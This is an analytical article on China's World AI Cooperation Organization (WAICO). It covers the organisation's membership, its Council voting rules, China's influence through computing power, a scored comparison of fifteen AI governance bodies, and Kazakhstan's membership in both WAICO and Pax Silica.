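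Eight more governments signed on 30 and 31 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names them as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. On 6 November the Standing Committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement. Three days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that China was the first state to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members.

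China therefore appears to count the July latecomers as founders, although they signed a finished text. In Intelsat or MacAskill's consortium, a founder helps to write the rules and keeps a privileged share of the votes. In WAICO the title seems to bring little except prestige. China gives up nothing by granting it, and the offer probably encouraged hesitant governments to sign early. WAICO was still not fully running in November, when Guo promised to press ahead with making it operational.

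### Votes in the Council

The agreement creates only two organs, a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, writes that under Article 7 the Council decides in plenary session, with at least two-thirds of all members present, and tries to reach consensus. If every effort at consensus fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a decision.

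With 38 members, the Council would need 26 present to make a decision. If only 26 came and all voted, 18 votes would be enough, which is less than half the membership. If all 38 came and voted, a decision would need 26 votes, so 13 members could block it. Thirteen absences would stop the Council from deciding anything. Magliveras thinks the article may cause problems in WAICO's early stages. Low attendance is an obvious possibility, since many members are poor countries with small foreign services.

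On paper, these rules treat members more equally than any of the American-led designs. The United States started with 61% of the votes in Intelsat, and MacAskill would give it 52% of the shares in his consortium. China apparently has one vote out of 38 and would need twelve allies to block a decision.

In practice China will have much more influence than that. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that China has about 15% of the world's AI computing power, and that all the countries outside the United States, China and the EU share about 5%. Even if WAICO members held all of that 5%, China would have three-quarters of the organisation's computing power. Much of the 5% is in non-members such as Britain and Japan, so China's real share must be far higher. The Council can approve a project that China opposes, but it would struggle to find another member able to supply the models and chips.

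Money could matter as much as votes, because a host that pays most of the costs can refuse to fund what it dislikes. In June, a month before the signing, Guey and colleagues listed who pays and who decides among the questions that China had left open. The agreement settles who decides, but the summary of it in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, does not mention contributions, suspension or withdrawal.

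The summary is clearer about entry. Any state can join, and the Council can grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation. An undecided government could therefore attend as an observer before deciding whether to sign. The offer to "any state" implicitly excludes Taiwan, which Beijing does not regard as a state. When the People's Republic joined Intelsat in 1977, it insisted on being the only China there, and it is very unlikely to accept less in an organisation headquartered in Shanghai.

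### Who joined and who stayed away

SESEC lists 37 members:

- In Africa: Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Zambia.
- In Asia: Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. SESEC also puts Russia in this group.
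- In Latin America and the Caribbean: Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua and Venezuela.
- In Europe: Belarus, Georgia and Serbia.

A Chinese government-linked centre estimates that these countries have nearly half of the world's land and people. Ordinary population figures put their share of the world's people closer to 40%, or less than a quarter without China.

The list includes no member of the G7 or the EU. It also omits India, Singapore, Nigeria, Egypt and Mexico, and Oman is the only Gulf monarchy on it. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference that followed the signing, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so most of the governments represented there did not sign that week.

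Open entry has not given WAICO a very broad membership. It has more members than Pax Silica, which has 27, but most are countries that have no frontier AI industry and are not rich democracies. Intelsat also admitted almost any country, and six months after its agreements opened for signature it had 45 signatories, rich and poor, because it was building a service that nobody else could offer. WAICO has yet to offer anything comparable, and a rich country that wants Chinese open models can download them without joining.

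WAICO also includes several governments that a peaceful-use test would probably keep out. Russia and Belarus were among its first signatories, and CERN ended its cooperation with both over the invasion of Ukraine. Iran has barred nuclear inspectors from its damaged sites. A civil war broke out in Sudan in 2023, and the army seized power in Myanmar in 2021. Russia signed the agreement even though it commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, which include suppressing acts of aggression.

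Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa signed the same text. They are democracies with ordinary reasons to want help with AI, so it is hard to dismiss WAICO as a club of authoritarian states. Kenya also belongs to the international network of safety institutes, and it and South Africa signed the September call for mandatory testing of frontier models.

### What the members want from it

Most public evidence about members' motives comes from ceremonies, where guests tend to be polite about their hosts. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI. An Asian diplomat was more detached, telling Reuters that China had made progress in Southeast Asia by helping countries build AI capacity, and that it portrayed itself as the spokesman for countries left behind. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty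 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) repeated the diplomat's remarks.

SESEC describes three priorities for the organisation. The first is capacity-building through training, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is a platform to match countries that need AI systems with suppliers. The third is support for the UN's work on AI.

The capacity-building is modest so far. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, or 1,000 a year. If WAICO's other 37 members shared them all equally, each would get about 27 a year, enough to staff one good government office but not to build an industry. Xi made the promise to developing countries in general, so a government may not have to join WAICO to benefit.

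The matching platform could matter more commercially, because most of the suppliers would presumably be Chinese. A health ministry might find a Chinese company through WAICO and build its records system around that company's model. Its staff would learn the company's tools, and other hospitals would copy the setup. After a few years, the ministry would depend on the company, even though it had chosen freely at every step, because changing suppliers would mean retraining everyone.

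Standards could have a similar effect. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Six RCC countries had joined by then, and common standards may attract them, since a small country gains little from inventing its own. SESEC compares WAICO with the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and leaves open whether WAICO will bring genuine pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards. The voting rules would let other members reject a Chinese proposal, but those members would need engineers able to write a better one.

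### Scoring fifteen AI bodies

The most systematic attempt to place WAICO among its rivals is the study by Guey and colleagues. Besides classifying fifteen AI bodies and instruments by how they admit members, they scored what each one gives priority to. They read its founding statement and gave each principle 0, 0.5 or 1 according to how strongly the statement emphasised it. Five of the principles go into an index:

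orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index runs from −2, for a text concerned only with rights and safety, to +3, for one that ignores both. A text that fully emphasised sovereignty and development, and gave half weight to openness and safety, would score 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, the same as WAICO.

The other measures are simpler. Breadth runs from 0 for a small club to 1 for universal membership. Development, from 0 to 2, measures how far a body concentrates on closing the gap between rich and poor countries. Formalisation, from 0 to 5, counts how many parts of a working organisation already exist: a published charter, a secretariat, a budget of its own, rules for taking decisions and a settled list of members. These are the scores for twelve of the fifteen:

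| Body or instrument | Entry rule | Orientation | Breadth | Development | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| China's 2023 AI governance initiative | Any state | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| BRICS statement (a group of large emerging economies) | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |
| African Union strategy | Regional | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
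| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| Bletchley summit | Club | −1.0 | 0.60 | 0 | 2 |
| Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) | Values test | −1.0 | 0.50 | 1 | 4 |
| Network of safety institutes | Values test | −1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Values test | −1.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | Values test | −1.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 | 5 |

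All four bodies with a values test lean towards rights and safety, while the four open to any state score zero or higher. Guey and colleagues find that only WAICO and the 2023 initiative it grew out of combine universal entry with a strong lean towards sovereignty and development. The initiative is a declaration, so WAICO is the only organisation with this combination.

The study's finding on development is probably the most useful one for a government deciding where to apply. None of the eight Western or like-minded bodies gets the top score for development, and six of them get zero. Six of the seven other bodies get the top score. These results support China's complaint that rich countries' AI clubs have neglected poorer countries.

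The link between values tests and rights is less impressive because the method partly produces it. GPAI, founded in 2020, ties its work to human rights and its members' shared democratic values. A body with that entry condition will naturally mention rights in its founding statement, which the study scores. The safety institutes fit this group poorly, since their network has never published an entry rule.

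The index is also not centred on zero, because it adds three principles and subtracts two. A text that gave full weight to all five would score +1. UNESCO's score is exactly +1, so its document could be fairly balanced. The uneven scale does not affect the ranking of the bodies.

A development agenda does not depend on open entry either. The BRICS statement shares WAICO's focus on development but comes from a club, and the African Union's strategy is regional. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a harder case for the claim that WAICO is unique, since almost every state belongs to it and it works to close the digital divide. Guey and colleagues reply that the ITU is a technical agency within the UN, not a general organisation for governing AI. They concede that this makes their claim narrow.

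Most of the authors work at a Chinese university, so their judgements need checking, and they made this easier by publishing the scores and the data. They did not formally test whether other people would score the texts the same way. They also coded WAICO from China's 2025 description of its plans, and states usually promise more in a founding speech than in a negotiated treaty.

### How the predictions turned out

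The June draft of the study made three predictions, and the signatures allow a first check.

The first, that WAICO's members would be mostly developing countries largely absent from Western-led bodies, was right. The second, that joining would carry no political condition, also seems right, but China had said as much in advance. According to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), China was still welcoming all parties in June.

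The third prediction was that few WAICO members would also belong to GPAI. Three of the 37 do: Brazil, Senegal and Serbia. That sounds like very little overlap, but GPAI is small too. If 37 of the UN's 193 members joined WAICO at random, and GPAI had 28 member countries, the expected overlap would be

37 × 28 ÷ 193 ≈ 5.4

An overlap of three is lower than five, but not by enough to show that the two groups of states avoid each other. If Malaysia, another WAICO member, accepts its invitation to join GPAI, the overlap would rise to four.

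The study's formalisation score for WAICO, one point and the joint lowest in the set, is already out of date. The agreement gives WAICO a charter, a secretariat, voting rules and a list of members, which would raise its score to at least four, level with GPAI and the Council of Europe's convention. Most of these provisions still exist only on paper, but they are more than Pax Silica has written down.

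### Many members, weak rules

The argument against open entry is that it makes strict rules impossible. Guey and colleagues describe the trade-off fairly neutrally, saying that Western clubs accept fewer members to stay cohesive, while WAICO accepts "normative thinness" to gain breadth. Joining also reveals nothing about a state's intentions if it had to promise nothing to get in, a point Koremenos and co-authors make about easy entry.

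Suppose Kenya proposed that members should not supply AI for identifying protesters from video. Several member governments would object, and the Council, which looks for consensus first, would probably settle on a sentence about respecting national laws. Kenya could force a vote, but it would need 26 of 38 votes if everyone attended, and the governments it was trying to restrain might ignore the decision or leave. The Council would have similar trouble agreeing on a limit on AI training or a duty to admit inspectors.

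WAICO mostly does not need such rules, because a machine learning course, a set of recordings in a neglected language or a model that spots crop disease does little harm, whoever uses it. So the harm from misuse is small enough that almost any applicant passes the inequality for admitting a state. A values test would mainly hurt people who have no say in how their government behaves. Sudanese doctors need diagnostic tools more than most doctors do, and refusing to train them would not shorten the war.

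Each argument is right about some of the activities WAICO plans. The reply holds for training but weakens as the organisation moves towards supplying systems. Software that maps flooded fields from satellite images can also map troop positions, so a matching platform that served Sudan's agriculture ministry could end up serving its army. The suppliers' own governments could refuse export licences, but in most cases this safeguard would depend on China's judgement about its partners.

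Members could keep WAICO open to any state and attach conditions to individual projects. Anyone could take a course, but a government that wanted a surveillance or mapping system would have to accept audits of how it used the system. Like the early IAEA's inspections of particular reactors, these audits would not cover work that trained staff did elsewhere.

Open entry would become much riskier if WAICO began to share something scarce. Many of the strongest Chinese models are currently free to download, so members get nothing dangerous that outsiders lack. But in August Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models. If it imposed them and gave WAICO members privileged access, Russia and Iran would receive models that outsiders could not. China would have to choose between trusting all 38 members with these models and creating an inner tier, and a country that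 joined because all members were equal might be left out of that tier.

### Kazakhstan in both camps

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan becomes founding member of World AI Cooperation Organization* reported the WAICO signing but did not describe it as a change of sides. In September Kazakhstan also signed the call for mandatory tests of frontier models.

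Kazakhstan could join both Pax Silica and WAICO because their texts don't conflict. Pax Silica asks its members to rely less on unreliable suppliers but sets no targets, and WAICO's published aims do not require members to buy anything Chinese. Kazakhstan gets an American-backed plan to protect its minerals, a vote in WAICO, and good relations with the American and Chinese governments. These benefits make joining both well worthwhile for a country that borders Russia and China and sells to the West.

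Kazakhstan's case is limited evidence that states need not choose between the two sides. It has minerals that both want, which gives it more freedom to join both than Togo or Laos would have. Washington has also objected to double membership, although press reports in November still listed Kazakhstan among WAICO's members.

Other countries balance the two sides while joining only one group. Malaysia and Indonesia joined WAICO and stayed out of Pax Silica, but Malaysia still wants to buy chips from both Nvidia and Huawei. Governments get most of what they need from either side, such as chips, cloud services and models, from companies, and membership has so far had little effect on that trade.

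China has no matching rule against double membership. In November, shortly before Trump's trip to Shenzhen, its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO in an article for the *People's Daily*. The invitation was easy to make because the United States was very unlikely to accept, and it let China present the United States as the side that excludes others. If the United States did join, it would have one vote in 39.

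An American ultimatum would be easy for many governments to obey and would achieve little. A member could leave WAICO, keep downloading Chinese models and perhaps still send students on Chinese courses. It would lose goodwill in Beijing, which may be the most serious loss for Kazakhstan, given its long border with China. Washington would have to offer something of similar value in return, such as a guarantee that it would not switch off access to its models as it did in June.
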